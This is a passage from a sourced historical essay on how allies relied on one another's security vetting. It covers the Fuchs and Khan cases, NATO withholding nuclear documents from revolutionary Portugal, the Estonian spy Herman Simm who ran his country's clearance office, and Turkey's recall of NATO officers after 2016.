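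The Americans now wanted to find Fuchs's contacts in the United States but could not question him. The FBI sent an agent to London on the day of the arrest, and he went home on 11 March without an interview. British law barred outsiders from questioning a prisoner before trial, and afterwards the Home Office ruled that letting a foreign police officer interrogate a British convict would be unprecedented. MI5's head supported the American request but could not get it approved. The FBI complained to the Attorney General that the delay had seriously hindered its search. In early May the British government agreed to an interview on conditions, including that the agents keep to counter-intelligence and not ask about atomic matters as such. It dropped or softened the strictest conditions after the State Department objected. Two FBI officials questioned Fuchs between 20 May and 2 June. He picked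 out a photograph of Harry Gold, the Philadelphia chemist who had carried his papers to Soviet officials in New York.

The wait lasted three and a half months even though Britain was a close ally with every reason to help. A state that clears its own national usually also has custody of him, makes the law that governs any questioning, and keeps the file. A hostile government could have refused on those grounds without inventing an excuse.

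### The three-country talks and positive vetting

Talks between the three countries on atomic co-operation stopped when the news broke. *What's the context* (2020), an essay by the British foreign ministry's own FCO Historians, concludes that the relationship nevertheless did not fundamentally change. The practical question was what Washington would now require before accepting a British clearance.

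On 10 March 1950 the FBI suggested to the Attorney General that when a foreign government cleared someone for American atomic work, it should supply a report of its investigation, and the person should complete a questionnaire for the bureau. The report would have let the Americans see MI5's doubts about Fuchs. The questionnaire would have forced him either to disclose his past or to lie in writing, and investigators could later have used the lie against him.

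From the middle of 1950, officials from the three governments met to compare how each country screened its atomic staff, but the governments did not set up a common vetting office. In November an MP, Somerset de Chair, pressed Attlee to propose joint security arrangements to the Americans and Canadians, citing the strain that Fuchs and Pontecorvo had put on relations with Washington, according to Hansard (1950), the official record of Parliament. The officials' comparison was awkward for London because Britain still relied largely on the kind of check that had cleared Fuchs, a search of existing files for anything adverse. Officials came to call this negative vetting. The alternative, positive vetting, begins with a questionnaire, and investigators then talk to people who know the applicant.

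Kassimeris and Price judge that Attlee's government chose positive vetting for people in atomic work because it needed to show the Americans that it took security seriously. Other shocks added to the pressure, including the flight of Pontecorvo in 1950 and of two British diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, in May 1951. Positive vetting began around the start of 1952, and today's Developed Vetting descends from it. The talks therefore mattered mainly because they let a partner press for a better first check. Britain still decided who was trustworthy, but it now used a method in which the Americans had more confidence.

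The United States and Britain also extended the approach to France. According to a report by their Tripartite Group, officials of the three governments agreed on principles and standards in June 1951, and in the autumn of 1952 each government presented its system to the others, first in Washington, then London, then Paris. Partners who inspect each other's systems can notice a weak method but learn nothing about any particular person.

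Amid the new suspicion, MI5 extended its surveillance to scientists who had merely known Fuchs, watched some of them for years, and damaged careers on little evidence. Those it watched included Peierls, whose word had helped to clear Fuchs.

### Khan and the shared centrifuge

The second case began on 4 March 1970, when Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo, named after the Dutch town where one of the joint plants would stand. They agreed to pool their secrets and enrich uranium together with gas centrifuges, and the companies they set up to do this became known as Urenco. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect at the wall and the lighter uranium-235 stays nearer the centre. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, if run for longer, material for a bomb.

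The three governments made security part of their agreement from the start. The treaty's preamble, printed in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1970), refers to an interim agreement on security procedures and classification that they signed with the treaty, and says they intend to apply security measures under a common classification policy. The interim agreement ended in July 1971, according to *Interim Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1970) in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, and the main treaty came into force in the same month. A common classification policy ensures that a German drawing marked secret is also secret in Amsterdam, but not, by itself, that all three countries would trust the same people with the drawing.

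From 1972 to 1975 Khan worked for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that was a subcontractor to the Dutch side of the project. Normally a person's home state did the vetting, but Khan was a citizen of Pakistan, which was outside the partnership and had nuclear ambitions of its own. The usual account is that the Dutch authorities gave him a limited clearance after a fairly light check, and that FDO let him see more than it covered. He knew German from his student years in West Berlin, and in the autumn of 1974 the Almelo plant borrowed him for about two weeks to help translate West German documents on an advanced centrifuge. This work gave him access to designs that his clearance did not cover.

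If that account is right, the German partner lost its secrets at least as much because a subcontractor did what was convenient as because an investigation was faulty. A company that needed a translator and had a pleasant, capable employee who knew the language had little reason to call the security office.

It is harder to establish what Khan took. An interdepartmental working group of Dutch officials investigated and reported in 1979. The government sent a version to parliament in February 1980 in which the group said it could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret centrifuge data or passed them to a foreign power. Kernenergie in Nederland, a website critical of the nuclear industry, quotes the passage and calls the version heavily censored. In January 2005 the Dutch radio programme Argos obtained the secret original. According to the original, Khan had been able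 to copy the technology of the 4M, then a highly advanced centrifuge, while he was at FDO. The version sent to parliament had not mentioned the 4M. Dutch ministries published the 1979 report later in 2005, according to *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* on the city archive site openresearch.amsterdam. The finding that Khan could copy the technology is more useful for judging the project's security than the finding that theft could not be proved, because an employer can know which papers it gave an employee even when it is difficult to prove that he carried them abroad.

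Britain relied on the Dutch government for its knowledge of Khan's breaches. The Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, why the Dutch had known of the breaches for four years without telling Britain. Without confirming or denying the four-year delay, Thatcher replied that how far Dutch officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities was one of the questions in the Dutch report, which Britain had received in confidence, and that she could not discuss its findings (Hansard, 1980).

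Her Dutch counterpart, Dries van Agt, had assured her on 6 December 1979 that the Netherlands was doing everything possible to prevent a repetition, and the three governments followed this up through diplomats and Urenco's joint committee. The British energy secretary wrote to the Dutch economics minister in February 1980. These assurances about intentions do not show that the partners adopted a specific reform comparable to the introduction of positive vetting after Fuchs.

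In February 1981 the Dutch justice authorities announced a criminal inquiry into Khan, but issued no arrest warrant because Pakistan would not extradite him. They also opened preliminary inquiries into FDO and a second firm. Once Khan had returned to Pakistan, the threat of prosecution that normally backs a clearance had no effect. In 2004 he admitted selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran.

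### Would a second check have found more?

Both cases suggest that a partner with secrets at stake should vet foreign colleagues itself. A second check on Fuchs would have faced many of the same limits as the first. He had spent most of his life in Germany, then an enemy country, where neither ally could make inquiries. His friends in Britain and at Los Alamos suspected nothing, and MI5's surveillance in 1947 found nothing. But the FBI's summary shows that by the time of his exposure the Americans had several pieces of information about him that his British clearance did not reflect.

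| Information about Fuchs | Who had it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Party membership, accepted by an aliens tribunal, if Rebecca West was right | A British tribunal | 1939 |
| Gestapo report naming him as a communist | British government | By 1941 |
| Intercepted Soviet telegrams about "Rest" | American code-breakers | By April 1949 |
| His brother-in-law's past membership of the Communist Party in Massachusetts | FBI | By September 1949 |
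| His name in a notebook belonging to Israel Halperin, a Canadian mathematician | FBI | By September 1949 |
| His name on a captured German list of communists and Soviet agents | FBI | By September 1949 |

The FBI's dates show only when it gave the information to the British. Some of it must have come after the war, since the German list was a captured document. Fuchs feared such a discovery, and told Gold that British troops had reached Kiel, where he had been a student leader, before the Russians did and might find the Gestapo's file on him. An FBI check in 1944 could have turned up his sister's husband at most. By the time of his 1947 visit, the German records were in Allied hands, and a search might have ended his spying two years sooner, though too late to protect the bomb designs.

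The reply is weaker for Pontecorvo. He lived in the United States from 1940 until he joined the Anglo-Canadian team in early 1943, so the Americans were better placed than the British to know what he had done there. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought he might have shown his sympathies in those years, and noted that the FBI had no responsibility for checking. The British vouched for a man who had lived mostly in Italy, France and America, so an American check could have added useful information.

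Records were only part of the problem. Greenglass, a US citizen, had joined the Young Communist League in New York at 16, and the US Army's own procedures still let him into Los Alamos. If the Americans had learned that Fuchs had been a communist, they would have weighed that against his value as a first-rate theorist, during a war in which the Soviet Union was an ally. Many people with the same background passed vetting on both sides of the Atlantic. A second check with the same standards would probably have cleared Fuchs too, whatever it found.

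This makes it hard to estimate the error rate of borrowed vetting. The Joint Committee's staff counted four betrayers among the few hundred people who knew enough to do serious damage, which suggests a rate of roughly one in a hundred, or more if others escaped notice. Three of the four had British assurances, although the British were a minority of the project. That makes the borrowed clearances look less reliable than the Army's own, but three cases, one of them unproved, are too few to show that they were. They do show that a government can vouch in good faith for a spy more than once in the same project.

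Partner states' files would probably have helped even less in Khan's case. By most accounts he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister only after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, when he had been at FDO for two years. West German files from his student days would probably have described a hard-working foreigner with no political record, and British files would probably have contained nothing on him. A rule at Almelo that staff had to ask the German owners before a subcontractor's Pakistani employee translated their designs might have protected them, because the owners could have refused without having a file on him.

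## Portugal in 1974 and 1975: allies stop sharing with a government they no longer trust

After a revolution in 1974 brought communists into Portugal's cabinet, the other NATO members withheld their most sensitive documents from Lisbon and pressed Portugal to leave the group that plans for the use of nuclear weapons. These measures applied to the Portuguese state regardless of anyone's clearance, because the allies doubted the government itself. Britain and the Netherlands, by contrast, were loyal partners when their checks failed to stop Fuchs and Khan.

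### Communists in the cabinet

On 25 April 1974 a group of officers called the Armed Forces Movement overthrew the dictatorship that António de Oliveira Salazar had established in the early 1930s. The provisional government that took office in May promised to honour Portugal's treaties, including the North Atlantic Treaty. One of its ministers was Álvaro Cunhal, leader of the Portuguese Communist Party, which had close ties to Moscow.

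In the master's thesis *Relações de Portugal com a NATO entre 1974 e 1976*, Direito (2017) traces the invitation to Cunhal partly to the socialist leader Mário Soares, who became foreign minister. Soares refused to serve unless the communists did too, because he wanted them to share the blame if the government became unpopular. José Sanches Osório, one of the officers behind the revolution, later recalled that some officers had privately wondered whether a communist minister would be a problem for a NATO member. Neither the Movement nor the ruling junta raised the question.

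Iceland had communists in government before Portugal did. In 1956 it formed a coalition that included a communist-led alliance and wanted American troops to leave, but the coalition dropped that demand after the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising that autumn. Iceland has no armed forces, so it had no officers to post to allied commands. Portugal had a large army, generals with long NATO experience and an allied command at Oeiras, near Lisbon.

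Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, feared that other southern European countries would follow Portugal's example. The Americans also feared that a government under Soviet influence would hand over NATO's secrets. Their alarm grew in July 1974, when Vasco Gonçalves, an officer Kissinger believed to be a communist, became prime minister. It grew again at the end of September, when the conservative president, General António de Spínola, resigned and General Francisco da Costa Gomes replaced him.

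### The secretary general's letter

On 4 July 1974, ten weeks after the revolution, NATO's secretary general, Joseph Luns, wrote to the head of the Portuguese delegation. He suggested that a small working group, made up of Portuguese and American officials and himself, study how Portugal could protect the NATO documents it received. Until the group reported, he proposed to keep custody of documents classified Cosmic Top Secret or marked ATOMAL, the label for atomic information that the United States or Britain has released to the alliance. He asked that other classified documents go to Portugal only if they directly concerned it. Direito takes this account from a Portuguese note of May 1975 by João Salgueiro.

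Luns also advised the Portuguese to stay away from the Nuclear Planning Group, in which defence ministers discuss the alliance's nuclear weapons. He cited the special requirements of the United States and its Congress. Portugal's seat would stay open until the working group's report allowed it to return.

Luns could only advise, and the restrictions on documents were looser than his letter proposed. In April 1975 the US mission to NATO reported in a secret cable that Portugal was receiving all secret information except Cosmic Top Secret and ATOMAL documents. Luns thought any further restriction would provoke a harmful reaction in Lisbon. NATO Secret papers were therefore still going to a government whose prime minister the Americans distrusted.

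### How Portugal left the Nuclear Planning Group

The Nuclear Planning Group was due to meet in Rome on 7 November 1974, with Portugal taking part. *Um envolvimento de “baixa intensidade”*, a history of American policy that draws on US cables and minutes, describes how Kissinger prevented this. On 22 October he told his staff that he opposed Portuguese participation. Arthur Hartman, his senior official for Europe, saw no difficulty if the Portuguese withdrew. If they refused, he recommended moving the meeting to Brussels and postponing it. He said the European allies agreed that Portugal should not take part, but that some preferred to delay the meeting until after the Portuguese elections.

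Two days later Kissinger asked Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, to support a postponement. Then, through the US embassy in Lisbon, he asked Costa Gomes to withdraw Portugal himself. He said that Costa Gomes, as a soldier, would understand how sensitive the group's discussions were, and that Cunhal's presence in the cabinet made it doubtful that Portugal could protect them. He also told Costa Gomes that a recent inquiry into NATO security had recommended keeping Portugal out of the group and away from documents on the nuclear arsenal. That inquiry may have been the study Luns proposed in July.

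Costa Gomes agreed. According to the US ambassador's report of 2 November, he said he would instruct Portugal's representative at NATO to withdraw from the group and all related activities, to avoid embarrassing "our American friends" and other members. The allies postponed the Rome meeting.

German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had suggested holding meetings with nothing sensitive on the agenda instead of taking a stand against Portugal. Direito reports that other allies also disliked the American solution because the group symbolized consultation among equals. This fits Hartman's account if the Europeans accepted that Portugal should not hear nuclear secrets but objected to singling it out. *A Revolução Portuguesa no WikiLeaks*, Joaquim Marques de Sá's survey of declassified US cables that WikiLeaks republished, finds that Canada and several European governments were also worried about the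 security of NATO programmes.

In March 1975 the allies held a military exercise, WINTEX 75, without Portugal. According to Salgueiro's note, they had planned a conventional war exercise but added the use of nuclear weapons under American pressure, which became the reason for leaving Portugal out. Nobody consulted the Portuguese delegation first. Salgueiro blamed the NATO secretariat and the Americans for manipulating the decision. His note is only the Portuguese account, and the allies may have had military reasons for changing the exercise.

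### Agreement on nuclear planning, protest over documents

Portugal's leaders gave differing accounts of what had happened. Vítor Alves, a minister and a leading member of the Armed Forces Movement, told European journalists in early November that nobody had removed Portugal from the Nuclear Planning Group and that the allies had merely postponed a meeting. Later that month he said that Portugal had no nuclear weapons, did not want any and was not interested in the group. Costa Gomes told *Le Monde* in December that a small, peaceful power had no interest in NATO's nuclear affairs.

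On 8 November a news agency asked President Costa Gomes about reports that NATO had begun to hide very secret information from Portugal. He replied that this should worry NATO more than Portugal, because the alliance would be denying its own spirit. Four days later his chief of staff, Lieutenant Colonel Ferreira da Cunha, told an American diplomat that the president regretted the exclusion and had expected the United States to handle it more discreetly. In December Costa Gomes told *Le Monde* that he would find it offensive if the allies kept denying Portugal access to NATO material.

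Ferreira da Cunha also gave the Americans a reason to continue. According to a US cable of 15 November, he asked them for a direct channel to the president's office, saying that communists had infiltrated the foreign ministry and other possible contacts. Portugal's ambassador to NATO answered to that ministry. The warning deserves some caution, because he was also asking for American economic aid and had an interest in presenting the president as the safe man to deal with, but it still came from a senior aide to the head of state.

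### Why the allies acted on documents and not on people

Kissinger talked of expelling Portugal from NATO if it went communist, according to Unredacted's *The US Military Had a Contingency Plan to Take Over Portugal* (2010), but the North Atlantic Treaty has no expulsion clause. The allies controlled their own documents, and the secretary general's staff distributed many of the papers that the alliance produced jointly. Withholding a document required neither a vote nor a finding that a member had broken the treaty.

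This was also the only measure that could affect Cunhal, who was a minister and the person the Americans were most worried about. If ministers could see NATO secrets without a clearance in 1974, as they can under the present directive, examining the clearances of Portuguese colonels would not have stopped him from asking for the papers.

The allies also would not have learned much from the clearances themselves. Portuguese staff already at NATO when the revolution came had been cleared by a dictatorship that had persecuted communists for decades, so they were unlikely to be party members. The danger came from the people the new government would appoint and the orders it might give to existing staff.

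Costa Gomes's own reliability did little to settle the matter. He had worked with NATO since 1951 and had spent two years in Norfolk, Virginia, where the alliance had its Atlantic headquarters. When he visited Washington in October 1974, President Gerald Ford told him that the United States could not accept communists within NATO. Costa Gomes cited his long record as reassurance, but Ford replied that Congress and the White House needed guarantees that Portugal would not move towards another alliance. Kissinger had advised Ford that Costa Gomes was a moderate, and relied on his good faith when asking him to withdraw from the nuclear group.

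Neither Luns's suggestions nor Kissinger's message to Costa Gomes covered the Portuguese officers and officials already serving in allied commands and at NATO's headquarters. A command could have ended an officer's access on its own authority, but it is unclear from the two texts whether any did. If none did, a Portuguese officer at an allied headquarters could have kept reading plans that Luns was withholding from Lisbon, and his government could have ordered him to report their contents.

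### Advantages of withholding

Withholding information was quick, and the allies could reverse it without admitting a mistake. Luns offered to keep Portugal's seat open, and nobody had to accuse a Portuguese official of disloyalty. The allies could also still help the country. In December 1974 the United States announced an aid programme that included $20 million in private loans for housing, and offered experts in agriculture, transport and health.

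There was also a case for leaving Portuguese officers in their NATO posts. Frank Carlucci, who became US ambassador in January 1975, doubted that the communists would take power, partly because he thought the link with NATO decisively influenced the attitudes and professionalism of the Portuguese military. If he was right, sending officers home would have cut the alliance's ties with the people best placed to resist a communist takeover.

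The allies had few options between withholding documents and taking much harsher measures. On 27 March 1975, two weeks after a failed right-wing coup had strengthened the radicals in Lisbon, Kissinger asked Ford, "What do we do if this kind of government wants to stay in NATO?" According to the US State Department's *Portugal, 1973–1976*, he added that the United States would probably have to "attack Portugal" whatever the outcome and drive it from the alliance. The context suggests that he meant a political attack. In another conversation, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger told Kissinger that there was a plan to take over the Azores, the Portuguese islands where the United States had an air base.

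### Limits of withholding

Withholding new documents could not protect what Portuguese ministers, officers and clerks had read before July 1974. Papers already in Lisbon's registries stayed under Portuguese control unless Portugal returned or destroyed them. The allied command at Oeiras also depended on Portugal as its host state. In February 1975 *The New York Times* reported that the Soviet Union had asked to use Portuguese ports for its fishing fleet, which NATO officials had long suspected of carrying intelligence-gathering equipment. One possible port was Figueira da Foz, north of Lisbon. European diplomats doubted the story.

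The withdrawal from the Nuclear Planning Group also depended on Portugal's consent, so the method worked best against a government that was not truly hostile. Costa Gomes agreed because he wanted American aid and good relations with the alliance. A government working for Moscow would have had good reason to refuse and insist on its seat. The allies could then have postponed the meeting, as Hartman suggested, but each delay would have deprived all of them of nuclear consultation. They could also have met privately without Portugal, but that would have moved real decisions out of NATO.

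The purpose of the exclusion was also unclear, which made it hard for Portugal to know how to end it. Luns's working group suggested that Portugal could return once its documents were safe. Kissinger told Genscher that his concern went beyond protecting secrets, and that Portugal's leaders should not assume they could keep communists in government without consequences. A better registry and stricter vetting would therefore have met the working group's condition but not Kissinger's. *Um envolvimento de “baixa intensidade”* treats the exclusion as mainly a security measure that also served as pressure. Kissinger's letter suggests that pressure was the main purpose, and that security was the argument most likely to persuade Costa Gomes and the Europeans.

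Portugal's election in April 1975, in which the communists came a distant third, did not make the political test easier to meet. Ford then told Gonçalves that the vote was encouraging, but that he feared communist influence in Lisbon would be reflected in NATO. Gonçalves replied that this did not happen, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. State Department records show that in September Kissinger expected a split with the Europeans over communists in the Portuguese government and opposed aid while the communists remained.

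The crisis eased on 25 November 1975, when moderate officers put down a revolt by radical military units. Communists left the cabinet in July 1976, when Soares formed the first government under a new constitution. The return to normal sharing is harder to date. The restrictions on Cosmic Top Secret and ATOMAL documents were still in force in April 1975, and Luns had tied their end to the working group's report without setting a date. Direito never received permission to use the Portuguese foreign ministry's archive, and he writes that many documents on Portugal's relations with NATO remain confidential.

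## Estonia: the spy who ran the clearance office

Portugal's allies distrusted its government and were selective about what they sent it. Estonia's allies had no such doubts when it joined NATO in March 2004. They sent their documents to an office in the Estonian defence ministry headed by Herman Simm, who had worked for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, since 1995. As Estonia's national security authority from June 2004 to November 2006, Simm received secrets from NATO and the European Union and issued the certificates that allowed Estonian officials to see them.

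### From the Soviet police to the defence ministry

The most detailed official account is the *Annual Review 2008* of the Estonian Security Police, the domestic security service that arrested Simm. It is full of praise for the service's own work, but it gives exact dates and counts of documents. Simm joined the Soviet police in Estonia in 1966 and rose to colonel. The KGB, the Soviet security service, first contacted him in 1968. He was its informant from 1985 until Estonia regained independence in 1991, and he helped it watch foreign visitors. He then rose through the police of the new state, became its national chief in December 1994 and lost the job the following May.

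In July 1995, Valery Zentsov approached Simm in Tunisia. Zentsov, a former KGB officer in Estonia, was officially a pensioner but now worked for the SVR. Simm says that Zentsov threatened to expose his KGB past, according to *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* (Schmid and Ulrich, *Der Spiegel*, 2010). The Security Police did not believe Simm was blackmailed. They thought he was bitter about losing his post and wanted money and recognition. NATO's investigators also considered the possibility that Simm had never stopped working for Moscow.

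Simm started at the defence ministry on 3 August 1995, within weeks of the meeting in Tunisia. The dates of his posts come from the Security Police.

| Dates | Simm's post in the defence ministry |
|---|---|
| August 1995 – August 1996 | Head of the information analysis bureau |
| August 1996 – January 2001 | Head of the service that maintained state secrets |
| February 2001 – May 2004 | Head of the state secrets protection department |
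| June 2004 – November 2006 | Head of the security department and national security authority |
| November 2006 – March 2008 | Adviser |

Simm held a permit for Top Secret material from November 1995 until 13 May 2008, and he passed every check it required. In 1995 the law gave the Security Police ten days to investigate him. They found no reason to refuse him, and they would have had to justify a refusal, which he could have challenged in court. The KGB had left lists of its officers and agents in Latvia and Lithuania but not in Estonia, so a search of the files could easily miss an informant. Simm had been spying for almost twelve years when, according to the interior minister, Jüri Pihl, he passed "very serious checks" in the first half of 2007 (Withers, 2008, *Simm had security clearance in 2007*).

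Before Estonia joined NATO, the alliance's experts had also examined the country's system for protecting secrets and concluded that it met NATO's requirements. They may well have been right about the system, but Simm was the one applying it.

### How the SVR ran him and what he gave it

Zentsov told Simm to hide rolls of film in empty drink cartons, crumple them and drop them in park bins, never using the same bin twice. Estonia deported Zentsov in 1999 for staying without a residence permit. His successor, Sergei Yakovlev, had no visible link to a Russian embassy and lived under a false name as a Portuguese citizen. He met Simm elsewhere in Europe, during Simm's business trips and holidays, and gave him a digital camera, a laptop and a pill box with a false bottom for memory cards. Schmid and Ulrich put Simm's pay at about €1,000 a month, plus €200 for health care. The Security Police could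 prove total payments of 1.3 million kroons, about €85,000. The SVR told Simm that it had made him a major general, but later admitted that this was untrue.

The Security Police counted at least 24 documents containing Estonian state secrets and 362 classified documents from foreign states and international organizations, of which 33 were Secret, 247 Confidential and 82 Restricted. From September 2001, Simm also collected at least 2,908 internal ministry papers that were sensitive but not state secrets. Press reports of nearly 3,000 documents, such as HeraldNet's *Estonian official convicted of treason in spy case* (2009), may be based mainly on these internal papers. The count covers only what investigators could prove, mostly from computer evidence, and probably misses much of what he passed on film in the 1990s.

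NATO's own assessment, a classified 141-page report obtained by *Der Spiegel*, is far more severe. It calls Simm the "most damaging" spy "in Alliance history" and concludes that he handed over thousands of NATO documents, some of them on the alliance's cipher systems. RFE/RL (2009), the American-funded broadcaster, reported that the damage to intelligence was probably limited. The United States, Britain, France and Germany filter what they give to NATO, and officials said that Simm's spying had cost the allies no agents. The two judgements are compatible if the worst losses were in communications, because a large ally can keep an agent's name out of NATO's files but has to share cipher procedures with everyone who uses the system.

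One leak is harder to reconcile with the milder view. According to Schmid and Ulrich, participants at a 2006 counter-espionage conference in Brunssum, the Netherlands, received a CD that named all known and suspected Russian spies in NATO and gave details of double agents. Simm passed it on and received a €5,000 bonus. Even if no agent was lost, Russia could tell which of its people the allies were watching, and withdraw them or use them to mislead the allies.

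### Why a clearance officer does a different kind of damage

When an ordinary official turns out to be a spy, investigators can list the documents he could open and assume that the other side has them. With Simm, they also had to consider whether he had cleared someone Russia wanted inside NATO, obstructed someone it wanted kept out, or told Moscow about the weaknesses of honest candidates. A foreign service could use the debts, affairs and drinking habits recorded in a vetting file to pressure or recruit the person.

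Public accounts differ on how much of the vetting Simm controlled. *Der Spiegel* describes him as responsible for background checks, which involved up to 60 questions about each candidate, including any weakness for cars, women or alcohol. The Estonian Security Police say his office issued certificates for foreign secrets, and their review shows that other agencies carried out many of the investigations. The Security Police checked civilians, and the General Staff checked soldiers until the end of 2008. This division would have made fraud harder, because the two offices' records would have conflicted if Simm had certified someone the Security Police had rejected.

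The division protected the files much less. The criminal case included personal data that could help a foreign service find and recruit other Estonians. Simm had passed on background information about several citizens and officials, according to The Baltic Times' *Informant sentenced to twelve years* (2009). A Security Police spokesman, Andres Kahar, said that Russia had not recruited or tried to recruit anyone using this information. His service was well placed to know of failed approaches that people had reported, but anyone who had been recruited would have kept quiet.

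NATO now requires a member state to ask other allies to search their records before it renews a clearance. If Estonia already did this in Simm's time, he could also have read what allied services knew about other Estonians and hidden unwelcome replies from his colleagues.

### Arrest and sentence

Like Fuchs, Simm was not caught by a security check. According to *The Baltic Times*, which draws partly on *The Economist*, Yakovlev tried to recruit a senior official in another country, the official reported him to his own counter-intelligence service, and watchers then saw Yakovlev meet Simm. Schmid and Ulrich say that it is unclear what first raised suspicion, and that the German foreign intelligence service and the FBI took part in the investigation.

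The Security Police opened a criminal case on 26 May 2008, two weeks after Simm's access had ended, and watched him through the summer. On 16 September they recorded Yakovlev calling Simm's mobile phone to cancel a meeting, a serious breach of the SVR's precautions. Three days later they arrested Simm, who confessed at once, and his wife, Heete, a police lawyer. They found secret documents, cameras and memory sticks at the couple's home and summer house.

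On 25 February 2009, after a plea bargain, Harju County Court sentenced Simm to twelve and a half years for treason, out of a maximum of fifteen. The court also ordered him to pay the state 20 million kroons, about €1.3 million, and to give up his earnings from the SVR. Prosecutors dropped the case against his wife for lack of evidence. The plea bargain suited both the court and the allies, because a full trial could have lasted a year and the Security Police would have had to vet the participants before they could see foreign secrets. A court granted Simm parole in December 2019 (Associated Press, 2019).

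### Did anyone re-examine the clearances?

Neither the Security Police's review nor Schmid and Ulrich's account of NATO's report mentions a re-examination of the certificates that Simm had issued, though one may have happened in secret. The review does say that security systems and the protection of information needed reassessing or rebuilding, and that work on the damage would continue. According to The Irish Times' *'Catastrophic' situation after Estonian unmasked as spy*, Jaanus Rahumägi, who chaired the Estonian parliament's security oversight body, told reporters that his side was analysing the screening system. That analysis concerned procedures and could have left every existing certificate in force. The only published result is the Security Police's statement that they had found no accomplices in other Estonian institutions.

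A proper review could have started by comparing each certificate issued while Simm was national security authority with the investigation behind it. This would have exposed certificates with no investigation or an adverse one. Because Simm could have destroyed the Estonian copies of warnings from allies, the allies would also have had to search their own records and resend whatever they had sent to his office. A new investigation would find nothing wrong with honest people whose files he had read, but they needed to be told that Russia might know their secrets, so that they would recognise an approach and report it. Delay could have left unjustified clearances valid for years. Under NATO's present limits, a Secret clearance from 2006 could run until 2016.

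In January 2009 Estonia's Security Police took over vetting of the armed forces from the General Staff. They attribute the change to a new law on the defence forces and do not connect it with Simm. The office he ran, the National Security Authority, seems to have left the defence ministry since then, because its *Description of Rules and Procedures for Applying for Access* now appears on the Foreign Intelligence Service's website.

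### NATO's response

Soon after the arrest, several NATO and EU teams flew to Tallinn to assess the damage under an American officer's supervision, according to Fox News' *Russian Spy in NATO May Have Passed U.S. Missile Shield Secrets*. In 2009 NATO cancelled the accreditation of two Russian diplomats at its Brussels headquarters, which the Associated Press describes as retaliation for the case. This penalized Russia but did not address the weakness that Simm had exploited.

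Reforms aimed at that weakness are hard to find. Neither the Estonian review nor *Der Spiegel*'s account of the NATO report describes a change in how the alliance inspects national authorities. Under NATO's 2020 directive, approved twelve years after the arrest, a command that doubts a cleared person still reports this only to the authority that issued the clearance. For an Estonian officer in 2005, that authority was Simm's office.

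There is a reasonable case for leaving the rules alone, because Simm was one corrupt official in a loyal state, and sending every warning to a second office would give spies another office to penetrate. The case is weaker when the government itself may be untrustworthy, because a second office in another country would not answer to that government.

### If the whole government had been hostile

Simm was working against his own government, so he photographed documents in secret, travelled abroad to deliver them and told no colleague. He could not alter files that the Security Police held. When he left the office in 2006, he lost his power over certificates but kept his access to secrets. A hostile government would not face these difficulties. It could appoint anyone it liked to run the clearance office and order the security service to supply an investigation to match each certificate, so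 comparing the records would reveal nothing. It would receive its partners' warnings under NATO's own rules, and its officials could pass them to an adversary without breaking orders.

Much would depend on whether the allies knew that a government had turned hostile. They gave Simm, a Russian agent, a list of suspected Russian spies only because they trusted Estonia. They can stop sending such material the same day if a government breaks with them openly, as they partly did with Portugal, but a government that turned against them in secret would keep receiving it until they found out. A tip from outside the country, like the one that exposed Simm, might still come, because foreign officials would still report clumsy approaches and other services would still watch the people who made them.

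If a member state turned hostile, its partners would have to manage without the kind of help Estonia gave. Estonian police tapped the phone, searched the houses and found the memory sticks that showed what Simm had taken. The ministry he had betrayed as its head of security had every reason to help NATO's and the EU's investigators, and an Estonian court jailed him within six months. The allies of a hostile state could not send a team into its registry or question its officials. They would have to work out their losses from their own records of what they had sent, and they could not learn which clearance certificates the state had issued in good faith.

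## Turkey and Poland: governments that withdrew clearances from their own people

By withdrawing clearances or calling officials home, a government can shut out people whom the organization still trusts. This is the reverse of the risk in Herman Simm's case, where his office could have let in people whom Estonia should have refused. After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey removed about half of its officers from the commands under NATO's supreme commander in Europe. In December 2015, Poland's defence ministry forced out the colonel who ran a NATO-affiliated counter-intelligence centre in Warsaw, saying that he had lost his access to classified information. NATO treated both as national matters, as its rules largely required.

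### How the Turkish purge reached NATO

On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Cafarella, Sercombe and Vallee (2016), in *Partial Assessment of Turkey’s Post-Coup Attempt Military Purge*, counted nearly 10,000 service members detained in the first week, among them 143 generals and admirals. They judged that Erdogan was reshaping the armed forces as well as punishing the plotters. By October he had dismissed or arrested half of Turkey's generals and admirals, according to *Turkey’s Purges Weaken NATO* by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

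The purge reached Turks serving abroad within days. *Turkish crackdown nets top generals in NATO's Afghan force* (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 2016) reported that Turkey moved against its top generals in that force on 26 July. Foreign minister Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu later said that the United Arab Emirates had sent back two generals detained in Dubai, according to the German broadcaster DW. Around the end of September, Turkey ordered 149 military envoys at NATO posts to come home within three days.

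Several officials gave figures for the losses but counted different groups. Some of the figures come from an October 2016 Reuters report excerpted by the Atlantic Council. General Curtis Scaparrotti, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, gave his own to reporters on 7 December. *Some Turkish military officers at NATO seeking asylum*, in the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News, gives a count of asylum requests.

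| Figure | What it counts | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | Envoys ordered home within three days | Reuters, October 2016 |
| About 400 | Military envoys dismissed by October | A Turkish military official, to Reuters |
| 9 of 50 | Military staff left in Turkey's delegation at NATO headquarters | A Turkish official, to Reuters |
| About 150 | Officers recalled, detained or retired from Scaparrotti's commands | Scaparrotti, 7 December |
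| 38 to 40 | Soldiers from NATO bases who had applied for asylum in Germany | Turkish military sources, November |

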